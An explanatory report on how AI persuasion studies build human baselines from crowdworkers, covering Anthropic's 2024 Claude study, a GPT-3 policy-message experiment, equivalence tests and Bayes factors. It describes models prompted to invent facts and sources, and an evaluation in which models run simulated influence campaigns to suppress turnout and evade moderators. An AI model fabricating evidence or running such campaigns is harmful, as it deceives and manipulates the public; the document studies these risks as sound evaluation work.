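# Crowdworker-written arguments as the human baseline in AI persuasion studies

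## How a persuasion study compares people with language models

In a persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion, give them an argument and ask again. Since 2022, a growing number of these experiments have compared arguments from people with arguments from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers research up to October 2025, reports that the two are most often about equally persuasive, though the models are more persuasive in many studies. It found no study in which people were more persuasive than the models in every version of the design.

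Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, often wrote the human arguments in these studies. Researchers use the crowdworkers' results as the human baseline and compare the model's results with it. The significance of a tie depends on how the researchers built that baseline.

### From two ratings to a persuasive effect

Anthropic's *measuring model persuasiveness*, a 2024 report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes about the simplest version of the experiment. A participant reads a claim, for example that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, and rates their support for it from 1 to 7. They then read an argument for the claim, written by a person or a model, and rate their support again. The participant is the persuadee, and the person or model that wrote the argument is the persuader.

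Researchers randomly assign an argument to each persuadee so that the groups start out alike on average. They usually also hide whether a person or a model wrote it, because readers often rate a text as less persuasive when it is labeled as AI-written, though Noels and colleagues note that the label does not always have this effect.

The second rating can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the argument. People answer carelessly, think the matter over, or guess what the researcher is hoping for. To subtract these effects, researchers add a control group, whose members see or discuss something irrelevant between the two ratings. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had the control group read neutral texts on subjects such as the history of skiing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg,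 Wagner and colleagues (2026) had theirs chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Anthropic instead showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and ratings barely moved. This is a weaker check than the other two, because people who are certain of a fact have little reason to change their rating, while people with a half-formed opinion on a new policy may change theirs without seeing any argument.

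With a control group in place, the persuasive effect has a simple definition:

**persuasive effect = (mean change in agreement with the argument) − (mean change in agreement in the control group)**

In an invented example, 300 people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that their town should close its main street to cars. Then 100 of them read a crowdworker's argument, 100 read a model's argument and 100 read a page about beekeeping.

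| Group (invented figures) | First rating | Second rating | Mean change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker's argument | 48 | 55 | +7 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Model's argument | 50 | 58 | +8 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Control (beekeeping) | 49 | 51 | +2 | – |

The model leads by one point with or without the control group, because subtracting the same 2 points from both results doesn't change the difference. The control group provides the baseline for measuring how much each text persuaded readers. If the beekeeping readers had also moved by 7 points, the crowdworker's effect would be zero and the model's would be one point. The model could then be described as "about as persuasive as a human" even though both texts had persuaded almost nobody.

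Study designs vary. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an experiment with the early model GPT-3, compares groups using only one rating per person. Of the people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the thesis at issue, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. The effects are 23 and about 19 percentage points. Effects this large are unusual. Bai and colleagues measured effects of roughly 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale for model-written messages.

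Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model instead of doing the subtraction by hand. The model predicts each second rating from the first rating, the issue and the group, and allows for differences between individual persuaders and persuadees. Its estimate of the gap between a group and the control group replaces the result of the formula above. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had no control group of this kind, so they compared debates against the language model with debates between two people.

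### Attitudes, impressions and formats

An easier way to compare two texts is to ask readers which one seems more convincing. Noels and colleagues class such answers as proxies. A reader who already agrees with a text can rate it highly without changing their mind, while one who dislikes its tone may still be persuaded. Bai and colleagues make the same point about earlier research on model-written messages, noting that getting people to think better of a message may not change their attitude to the policy it addresses. A model can therefore match people on perceived quality without matching them on persuasive effect.

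Some researchers measure behaviour instead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards an assigned answer, right or wrong, and were scored on how often the quiz takers chose it. In one of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much money people gave to charity.

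Studies also differ in how they deliver the argument. Anthropic used static messages, which are single written arguments that the persuadee reads without replying, as did Bai and colleagues. Salvi and colleagues used live text conversations with a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues also used live text conversations, but these had no fixed sequence and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

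Writing a static message and persuading someone in conversation are rather different tasks. The writer of a static message can revise it but has to guess what the reader will doubt. In a conversation, the other person can state their doubts, and the persuader has to answer while they wait. Noels and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether conversation persuades more. Hackenburg's group found in a large experiment that conversation with a model was substantially more persuasive than a static message, but two other studies, by Havin and colleagues and by Argyle and colleagues, found no advantage. A human baseline from one format is therefore a poor guide to how people would do in the other.

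### Why crowdworkers, and in which role

A crowdwork platform keeps a pool of registered members. A researcher posts a task with its length, pay and filters, and members who pass the filters can take it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of American workers, recruited 1,060 people through Prolific, filtering for employment, US nationality, fluent English and a job with at least a quarter of the work on a computer or mobile device. Salvi and colleagues asked only that their debaters be adults in the United States. Filters like these shape a sample's demographics but don't select for skill or training in persuasion, so the people who then write or argue are lay persuaders.

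Crowdworkers' pay is modest. Salvi and colleagues paid each participant $3.15 for a task with a median length of 16 minutes, or about $11.80 an hour. Their 900 participants cost about $2,800 in total, before any platform fees. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary crowdworkers £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and paid professional canvassers £140 an hour for the same kind of conversation.

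Crowdworkers are also quick to find, which matters a lot in live studies, where two people have to be online at the same time. Salvi and colleagues could pair whoever was waiting every five minutes. To use champion debaters, researchers have to find them, agree on dates and brief them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs three weeks' notice.

Researchers can also assign crowdworkers to the role of persuader at random. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and randomly made 354 of them persuaders and the other 888 quiz takers. Persuaders and persuadees therefore came from the same population, and nobody volunteered to be a persuader. Random assignment from one population isn't possible when the persuaders have to be world champion debaters.

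Finally, using crowdworkers makes new results comparable with old ones. Hackenburg and colleagues were mainly interested in experts, but they still included 132 randomly recruited Prolific workers as a baseline and for continuity with earlier studies. They paid these workers on the same terms as Liu and colleagues had. Each study that uses crowdworkers gives later researchers a reason to use them too, whether or not they are the most informative comparison.

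In most of these studies, crowdworkers serve as both persuaders and persuadees, and each role raises a different concern. As persuadees, they may be inattentive or unrepresentative of the public. That is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a real campaign, but it affects the human's and the model's arguments roughly equally. As persuaders, the subject of this report, they may be unskilled or in a hurry, which lowers only the human score. One person can also fill both roles at once. When two people debated each other in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, each was both a persuader and a target, and the researchers took a data point from both.

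### Four choices behind a human baseline

*Who the researchers recruit* is the most visible choice. The human side can consist of crowdworkers, real propaganda, campaign material or specialists, and "human-level" could refer to any of these. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements, which the models outperformed. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited specialists, namely debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

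*The conditions of work* also affect the human baseline, since the same person will do better with time to prepare and a reason to try. Within a single project by Hackenburg and colleagues, notice ranged from none to about six weeks, and paid preparation from none to about 16 hours. Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated people can exaggerate a model's advantage, so they paid their persuaders for success. The same concern arises in other kinds of AI testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI, asks developers to state how much time and what resources the human participants had. The reason it gives is that failing to draw out what people can do sets the baseline artificially low and can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

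*How the researchers pool the results* is less obvious, but it can determine by itself whether the model appears more persuasive than people. In the invented example, suppose the crowdworkers' effect of 5 was an average over five writers, whose separate effects were 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10. The model's effect of 6 is higher than the average, equal to the second-best writer's and four points below the best writer's. Persuasion researchers mostly report the average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, instead has at least two experts attempt each task after paid reading time and uses the best attempt as the baseline.

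Comparing a model with the best-scoring writer can overstate that writer's skill. If only a few people read each text, the top score may be partly luck, and the writer would then score lower with new readers. The quantity of interest is the between-persuader spread, meaning how much true skill varies from one person to the next, and a ranking of observed scores exaggerates it.

*Limits on the model* affect how well it can do but leave the human score unchanged. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one condition in which the model had to match the debaters' pace, with messages of about 51 words and a wait of about 92 seconds before each. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Such limits can be useful, for example for finding out what a model's advantage consists of. But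 when the model ties with people under a tight limit, the tie may be due as much to the limit as to how persuasive the people were.

News reports seldom include these details. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by its Claude 3 Opus model and those by its human writers. The news site Axios reported the result under the headline *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), which is also the usual shorthand for such results. But Anthropic said the writers were not experts in persuasion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model is as persuasive as people who are.

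## The Anthropic study and its human writers

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic published the study that Axios summed up in its headline. They mainly wanted to know whether language models become more persuasive from one generation to the next. They tested two of the company's compact models, Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and three larger ones, Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. Their chart shows the models' results as bars and the human writers' result as a single line for comparison.

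### What the writers, models and readers did

Durmus's team chose 28 topics on which they expected people to hold their opinions loosely, including content moderation, ethical rules for space exploration and the proper use of AI-generated content. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56.

For the human arguments, the researchers randomly assigned three participants to each claim and asked each to write a message of about 250 words defending it. The writers could use any style or approach. They knew that other users would rate their work and that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus.

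The models wrote to the same length but got more guidance, because each one answered four different prompts for every claim:

- *Compelling Case* asked for an argument that would win over a reader who was undecided, skeptical or opposed.
- *Role-playing Expert* told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and to mix appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
- *Logical Reasoning* asked for convincing logic.
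- *Deceptive* allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources.

Three people read each argument and rated their support for its claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading. An argument's score was the average change in their ratings. Anthropic averaged these scores across all the human arguments to get the human score, and across all of a model's arguments and prompts to get that model's score.

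In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) count 3,939 ratings in the public dataset, about one for each of the study's 3,832 participants. For a reanalysis in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) extracted 672 ratings of Claude 3 Opus's arguments, 522 of the human arguments and 57 from the control group, which read Claude 2's arguments against indisputable facts. The remaining ratings come to exactly 672 for each of the other four models. The comparison between Opus and people therefore uses 1,194 ratings, less than a third of the total. At three ratings each, the 522 human ratings cover 174 arguments, six more than the design implies.

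The human arguments had the highest average score, followed by those of Claude 3 Opus. The difference was not statistically significant after Anthropic corrected for multiple comparisons, but the human arguments may still have been somewhat better. Within each size class, newer models scored higher than older ones. Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest overall.

Other researchers have cited this result in conflicting ways. Carrasco-Farré takes it as settled that Opus and people are equally persuasive and asks how the model does it. *HumT DumT* (2025), a paper on human-like language in models, cites the study for the claim that human writing is on average more persuasive than model text. The second reading is closer to the averages, especially with the older models included, but it leaves out that the human writers' lead over Opus could be noise.

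Opus and the human writers got similar persuasiveness scores, but their prose was noticeably different. In Carrasco-Farré's comparison of the texts, Opus wrote at a school grade level of 13.3 on a standard readability formula, against 12.2 for people, and used about a fifth more moral vocabulary. The significance tests seem to overstate the strength of this evidence, because every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, which suggests that each text was counted three times, once for each of its readers. The difference in grade level is still clear after widening the margin of error to allow for this.

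### Averaging over prompts and averaging over writers

Opus's score is an average over four prompts, but someone who wanted to persuade people with Opus would try a few and keep the one that worked best. Across all five models, that was the Deceptive prompt. Anthropic also found that logic and evidence, including false evidence, worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, so the expert-writer prompt probably lowered the average.

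The human score is an average across the strong and weak writers who happened to be in the sample. Someone hiring a writer to persuade people would not pick one at random from that group.

An invented example shows how much the choice of average matters. Suppose a model's four prompts have true scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 points, while the human writers average 0.50 and the best of them has a true score of 1.00.

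| Comparison (invented figures) | Model | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompt, average writer | 0.45 | 0.50 | People lead by 0.05 |
| Best prompt, average writer | 0.60 | 0.50 | Model leads by 0.10 |
| Average prompt, best writer | 0.45 | 1.00 | People lead by 0.55 |
| Best prompt, best writer | 0.60 | 1.00 | People lead by 0.40 |

Anthropic reported the comparison in the top row, which is a reasonable summary of the data and gives neither side an obvious advantage. But it compares a randomly chosen prompt with a randomly chosen participant, which interests few people outside research. The bottom row is the relevant comparison for judging what a well-run influence campaign could do with a model instead of a writer. Ideally, the human arguments in that comparison would come from the kind of writer a campaign would employ.

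Comparing the best prompt with the average writer would give the model an unfair advantage, and in this study it would also make it hard to separate skill at arguing from permission to lie. The Deceptive prompt explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The human writers could choose their own style, and their instructions covered only length and which side to take, but many of them probably assumed that they shouldn't make up statistics. Later work suggests that this is a general problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the prompting and training techniques that make chatbots more persuasive also make them less accurate.

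### Why three readers cannot find the best writer

The public dataset has enough ratings to fill in the lower rows of the table with real figures for prompts, but not for writers. Each of Opus's prompts produced 56 arguments with three ratings each, or 168 ratings, whereas each human argument has only three.

The usual measure of how far an average may be off is its standard error:

**standard error = spread of individual rating changes ÷ √(number of ratings)**

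The spread has to be assumed here, but the dataset gives some guidance. Labruna and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a reader's second rating from the first one and from a language model's scores for six persuasion strategies in the argument. Its typical error was about 0.8 points. When they simply asked OpenAI's o3 model to guess the second rating, the typical error was about 1.0. These errors are not quite the same thing as the spread of changes among readers of one argument, but they suggest that a spread of 1 point is about right. That gives:

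| What the score covers | Ratings | Standard error (assumed spread of 1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| One human argument | 3 | 0.58 |
| One prompt, one model | 168 | 0.08 |
| All of Claude 3 Opus's arguments | 672 | 0.04 |
| All human arguments | 522 | 0.04 |

A 95% margin of error is about two standard errors. A human argument that scored 0.5 could therefore have a true score anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.6, when most readers moved by only zero or one point. If the spread is 0.8 instead, the standard error falls to 0.46, and the range is still about −0.4 to 1.4.

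An argument's score also depends on where its three readers start. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, found that 97% of the readers in this dataset who began at the strongest agreement (7), where they had no room to move up, stayed there. Of those who began at the strongest disagreement, 74.4% stayed too. If two readers each move up by a point and the third started at 7, the argument scores 0.67 instead of 1, through no fault of its author.

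Suppose the three people who wrote on a given claim are equally good. Their scores will still differ, and the highest of the three will on average be about 0.85 standard errors, or 0.49 points, above the true value. An analyst who picked the top writer for each claim would find that these "best writers" scored on average half a point higher than all writers, though no writer was better than any other. Picking the best of the model's four prompts for each claim would add 0.59 points by luck. If the analyst then compared the top writers with the top prompts, the model would gain more from luck because it had four attempts per claim and the people had three.

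Real writers do differ, of course. Suppose that their true skill has a between-persuader spread of 0.2 points, which is another assumption. The share of a writer's apparent lead that is real, on average, is then

**skill variance ÷ (skill variance + error variance) = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.33) ≈ 0.11**

The top score among 174 arguments would be roughly 1.65 points above the average. Only about 0.18 of that would be skill, and with new readers the writer's lead would shrink to about that size, an effect called regression to the mean. The writer who was truly best would probably be someone else, with a lead of about 0.54 points. Even if writers differed greatly in skill, with a spread of 0.5 points, the top scorer would appear 2.1 points above average but really be about 0.9 above.

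If Anthropic also used these ratings to choose the most persuasive author, chance largely decided who won the bonus.

An analyst could partly remedy this by choosing the best writer for each claim using two of the three readers and taking the score from the third. That would remove the bias, since the third reader had no part in the choice, but the choice would still be close to a guess. More readers would help more, though each writer would need about 190 for a 0.2-point gap between two writers to reach significance. And if each writer contributes just one argument, no number of readers can separate a talented writer from one who drew an easy claim. A better design would take the top twenty or so writers from a first round, give them new claims and test the resulting arguments on new readers.

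Language models don't seem to work as extra readers, though they would be much cheaper than people. Anthropic found that the models' scores did not track people's well. The team suspected that models may favor their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read. Gong and colleagues later had GPT-4o judge whether arguments in the same dataset were persuasive, and it answered yes almost every time. Its answers matched whether the actual reader had moved by more than a point about a third of the time.

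The figures for prompts are better, but they are also imprecise. The standard error of the difference between one of Opus's prompts and the human average is about 0.09 points, so a lead would have to be roughly 0.17 points to be significant. In the invented example, the best prompt led the average writer by 0.10 points. With Anthropic's sample sizes, that would also have been reported as no significant difference.

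### Does the trend across models survive a weak baseline?

Durmus's team acknowledged that their writers may have had no formal training in persuasive writing, rhetoric or the psychology of influence, and that experts might have outperformed both the writers and the models. They added that this would not undermine their findings about the trend from one model to the next.

That reply is arithmetically correct. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2 is the difference between their scores, and neither is calculated from the human score. If Anthropic had hired speechwriters, the human score might have been higher, but the models' scores would have stayed the same. A weakness in the control group would not change the trend either, because Anthropic reported the control result separately and did not subtract it from the models' scores.

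The finding this reply defends is fairly modest, however. The trend consists of two compact models and three larger ones. If all five had been equally persuasive and chance had decided their order, every newer model would still have beaten the older ones in its class one time in twelve. The order alone is therefore weak evidence, and the case for a trend depends on the size of the gaps. A gap between two models with 672 ratings each needs to be about 0.11 points to be distinguishable from noise, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

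It is also unclear which differences between the models produced the trend. Anthropic wrote that persuasiveness increases "as models get larger and more capable", but each new generation of Claude differs from the last in its training data and fine-tuning as well as its size. AISI found that fine-tuning and the choice of prompt affected persuasiveness more than scale did. Anthropic also noticed that prompts worked differently on different models, so part of a newer model's advantage could come from following the study's four fixed prompts better. Extrapolating from the trend is therefore risky, even though none of this shows that the trend is wrong.

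The human baseline still matters for describing how high the trend has risen, so the reply about trends does not defend that part of the finding. Anthropic wrote that Opus was approaching human-level persuasiveness, and a series of bars rising to just below a human line suggests that the next model will cross it. Both the description and the forecast depend on where that line is. Untrained writers set it, so "approaching human level" means approaching the average of people who wrote one short text for a study.

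There is some evidence that more capable models did not keep getting more persuasive, at least for short texts. Noels and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group that compared 24 models with human-written messages. Models with around 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is mid-sized at most, already matched the human messages, and frontier models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than the human messages. Larger models may gain so little because a short message leaves little room for anyone to do better. If so, expert writers might not have raised the human baseline in Anthropic's study by much either, and the choice of writers would matter less than it first appears.

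### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2024 design on newer models, although Anthropic released its claims, arguments and scores. Later researchers have changed the method along with the model. Liu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in live chats with quiz takers, against people they paid for success. If a newer Claude does better there than Opus did in 2024, the cause could be the model, the live conversation or the task.

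Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including conversational tests of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so the average combines cases where models did better with cases where they did worse and is not strong evidence of a tie. The seven studies include the experiments by Bai, Salvi and Liu and their colleagues, and any weaknesses of the human persuaders in each carry over into the average. The Anthropic study is not among the seven; the meta-analysis searched five research databases, and Anthropic had published on its own website.

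Anthropic has since turned to testing whether models can run whole influence campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes an evaluation, introduced with the Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, in which models try to do this on a simulated social media platform, where they must get past moderators and opponents. In one scenario the model tries to suppress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to deepen divisions within a country. The score is the share of 70 criteria that the model meets. A version of Mythos Preview with reduced safety training met 59.5% of them in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps. In July 2026 Anthropic again tested a new model, Opus 5, on carrying out influence operations autonomously. The Mythos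 Preview scores can be used to compare Claude models with one another, as the 2024 trend could, but they measure how much of a campaign a model can complete, not how far readers changed their minds.

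## The GPT-3 policy-message study and how to read a finding of no difference

Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Opus with human writers found no significant difference. An earlier experiment, which Bai and colleagues ran in November and December 2022 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, also found none. They tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so their results are a poor guide to current models' abilities. But they reported enough detail to calculate how large a difference they could have missed, which makes the study a good example of how much a finding of no difference can establish.

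### Fifty writers and fifty model messages

Study 1 was about a total ban on smoking in public places. The researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers on Prolific to write static messages in favor of the ban, accepting only people who already rated their support for it at 60 or more out of 100. They asked for about 200 words, required at least 125, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message. The messages averaged 158 words. GPT-3 received the same request without the prize and produced 50 messages averaging 189 words.

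About 1,200 other Prolific members then rated the ban, read one text and rated the ban again. Each rating was the average of their answers to five questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who started above 95 and randomly assigned the rest to four groups of about 300. One group read the crowdworkers' messages, another read GPT-3's, and the control group read a neutral text. The last group read GPT-3 messages chosen by 300 further participants, who each picked the one they thought would be most persuasive from a set of five.

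Study 2 repeated the design with a ban on assault weapons, a much more polarized issue in the United States. It used GPT-3.5, messages of about 250 words and roughly 500 readers per group, with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Study 3 tested GPT-3.5 on four more policies but had no human-written arguments, so it can't be used to compare the model with people.

| Persuasive effect in points (95% interval) | Study 1: smoking ban | Study 2: assault weapons ban |
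|---|---|---|
| Model's messages | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| Crowdworkers' messages | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| Model's messages, picked by people | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| Model minus crowdworkers | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

GPT-3 did slightly better than the crowdworkers in one study and slightly worse in the other, and neither difference was significant. Across both studies, the picked GPT-3 messages beat the unpicked ones by 0.94 points, just short of significance (p = 0.052). Nobody picked among the crowdworkers' messages in the same way, but the result suggests that a campaign with someone to choose among GPT-3's drafts might have done better than the result in the table's first row.

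### What a non-significant difference leaves open

A significance test assumes that the true difference is zero and measures how surprising the data would then be. In Study 1 the p-value was 0.79, meaning that if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 79% of the time. This is a good reason not to claim a difference, but it doesn't show that the messages were equally persuasive, because an experiment with few readers or noisy ratings will often give a non-significant result even when a difference exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

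The 95% interval is more informative because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In Study 1, it runs from a model lead of 2.12 points to a human lead of 1.60. The crowdworkers' messages moved readers by 3.36 points, so a human lead of 1.60 would be nearly half of their effect.

Study 2 had more readers and a narrower interval, but its effects were also smaller. The interval extends to a human lead of 1.74 points, about three quarters of the human effect of 2.35. With a lead that large, GPT-3.5's messages would have moved readers by only about 0.6 points, which few people would call matching a human writer. The experiment can't exclude this possibility, though it is a pessimistic reading of the model's results because differences near the ends of an interval fit the data less well than those near the middle.

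The researchers mainly wanted to know whether model-written messages persuade anyone at all. Study 1 had enough readers for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2.85 points. That is sensitive enough to compare messages with a control group, but not to compare two kinds of message whose entire effects are only slightly larger than that.

### Which equivalence margins the data pass

To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and check whether the data contradict the assumption. Lakens recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests. Here it is for Study 1 with a margin of 2 points, using a standard error of about 0.95 points that follows from the published interval:

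1. Assume that the human messages are better by 2 points or more. The observed difference, 0.26 points in the model's favor, is at least 2.26 points away from that, or 2.4 standard errors. Chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, so the assumption fails.
2. Assume that the model's messages are better by 2 points or more. The observed difference is at least 1.74 points away, or 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce that about 3% of the time, so this assumption fails too.

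Once both assumptions are rejected at the 5% level, the two kinds of message count as equivalent to within 2 points. Checking that the 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin is a quicker way to reach the same decision, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. Converting the published figures gives intervals of −1.30 to 1.82 for Study 1 and −1.54 to 0.50 for Study 2.

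| Equivalence margin | Study 1 (larger p-value of the two tests) | Study 2 (larger p-value of the two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | Passes (0.03) | Passes (0.009) |
| ±1.5 points | Fails (0.10) | Fails (0.06) |
| ±1 point | Fails (0.22) | Fails (0.22) |
| Smallest margin that passes | ±1.82 points | ±1.54 points |

Passing at 2 points is limited evidence of equivalence because the margin is large relative to the effects. Two points is 60% of the human effect in Study 1 and 85% of it in Study 2, and larger than the effect of GPT-3.5's messages in Study 2. Under that margin, a message that moved readers by 0.4 points would count as equivalent to the crowdworkers' messages about assault weapons.

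Anyone who sets an equivalence margin after seeing the data can pick one that passes, and Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, prefer that researchers set it in advance. Bai's group preregistered only ordinary regressions, so their plan gives no margin to use here. Reporting the smallest margin that passes avoids the choice and lets readers judge for themselves whether it is small enough.

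The right margin depends on how someone will use the result. A regulator asking whether model-written persuasion deserves attention could accept a margin of 2 points, since the comparison with the control group already mostly answers that question. A campaign deciding whether to replace its writers would want a much smaller margin. By Lakens's formula, a test with a 1-point margin would need about 2,300 readers per group for the smoking ban and 1,700 for the assault weapons ban to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the messages were equally persuasive.

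Pooling the two studies helps a little, if we assume the true gap is the same for both policies. The combined difference is 0.29 points in favor of the crowdworkers, with a 90% interval from −1.14 to 0.57. That result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 1.2 points, which is still more than 40% of the average human effect.

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues gives a much tighter estimate, with a 95% interval for the average difference of −0.048 to 0.093 standard deviations. That whole interval is within 0.1 of zero, and 0.1 is half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. But persuasive effects are also small. Based on the spread that Study 1's interval implies, 0.1 standard deviations is about 1.2 points, or a third of the human effect. Hölbling and colleagues claimed only "insufficient evidence for a difference".

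Other descriptions have been less careful. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (February 2023), a news release about the preprint, described the model's messages as at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics", although only two of the six policies had human messages to compare. "At least as persuasive" would also be true if the model were ahead, so the claim needs only the first of the two tests. That test rules out human leads of more than 1.30 points for the smoking ban and 1.54 for the assault weapons ban. Smaller human leads remain possible, and the crowdworkers were ahead in Study 2.

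### What the Bayes factors add

Besides finding no significant difference, Bai's group reported Bayes factors of 24.57 for Study 1 and 22.74 for Study 2. Each is the probability of the data if the true difference is exactly zero, divided by their probability if there is some difference. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for zero difference. By the convention that Pawel and colleagues cite, anything above 10 is strong evidence, so these figures appear to be strong support for equality.

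The difficulty is with "some difference", which gives the data no definite probability until the analyst decides how likely differences of various sizes are. That decision is called the prior. For a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, the formula of Pawel and colleagues becomes:

**Bayes factor = √(1 + s²/σ²) × exp[−½ d² × (1/σ² − 1/(σ² + s²))]**

Here d is the observed difference, σ is its standard error, and s is the spread of the prior. A large s puts most of the prior probability on very large differences, which are inconsistent with the data, so the comparison strongly favors a difference of zero.

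Under this formula, the reported Bayes factors correspond to prior spreads of about 24 and 20 points. A spread of 24 puts half of the prior probability on gaps of more than 16 points, almost five times the human effect in Study 1. A spread of 2 points seems far more realistic for messages with effects of 2 to 4 points, and it reduces the Bayes factors to 2.3 and 2.4, which are weak evidence for equality.

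The problem is easier to see in Study 1's comparison of the picked GPT-3 messages with the crowdworkers' messages. The picked messages had an effect 1.68 points larger, a gap half the size of the human effect, yet the reported Bayes factor was 6.44 in favor of no difference. With a prior spread of 2 points, it would be about 0.7, slightly favoring a difference. The article also reports Bayes factors far above 10,000 for two secondary ratings, how compassionate and how ethical the policy seemed. By the same formula, factors that large would require a prior spread of more than 10,000 points on a 101-point scale, so they are probably errors.

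Statisticians disagree about how serious this problem is in general. *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses* warns that an extremely vague prior heavily biases the evidence toward zero. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* defends the usual default priors, arguing that they mislead only when the sample is small, the true effect is small and the prior expects a large one, and even then only modestly if the prior is reasonable. Groups of 300 to 500 are small for detecting a gap of about a point, and a prior that expects gaps of 16 points isn't reasonable here. The reported Bayes factors are good evidence against a very large difference, but the intervals had already ruled that out.

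There is also little reason to expect texts this different to be exactly equally persuasive. Readers thought the model's messages came from writers who were better informed, more logical and less angry, and that the crowdworkers told more stories. In an exploratory analysis of both studies, the model's messages worked better on readers who already leaned toward the policy. Someone whose support started at 80 moved about 1.5 points more than someone who started at 50. The crowdworkers' messages showed no such pattern. If this difference holds up, a tie on average depends partly on which readers the researchers recruited.

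### The writers are a sample too

The published intervals account for uncertainty from sampling readers but not from sampling writers. A different 50 crowdworkers would have written better or worse messages than the ones Bai's group recruited.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe a researcher comparing two treatments for depression. Each therapist sees several patients, and some therapists are better than others. If the researcher doesn't account for differences between therapists, a treatment can seem superior because a few good therapists provided it, and the result may disappear with different therapists. Such analyses produce too many false positives. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the same omission as common in studies that use samples of words, pictures or faces.

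In the policy-message study the messages are in the position of the therapists. Each had about six readers in Study 1 and ten in Study 2. The uncertainty in the crowdworkers' average has two parts:

**variance of the average = (spread between writers)² ÷ number of writers + (spread between readers)² ÷ number of readers**

An analysis that ignores the writers divides both parts by the number of readers, so it treats ten readers of one crowdworker's message as ten separate pieces of evidence about how well crowdworkers write. With enough readers, the calculated uncertainty would shrink to almost nothing, even with only 50 writers.

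The article's regressions predict a reader's second rating from the first rating and the group, with no term for the message or its author. Their degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations behind a test, are 892 and 1,501, almost the number of readers in the groups compared. When the researchers compared the wording of the messages, they instead treated each message as one observation, which gave 198 degrees of freedom for 200 messages.

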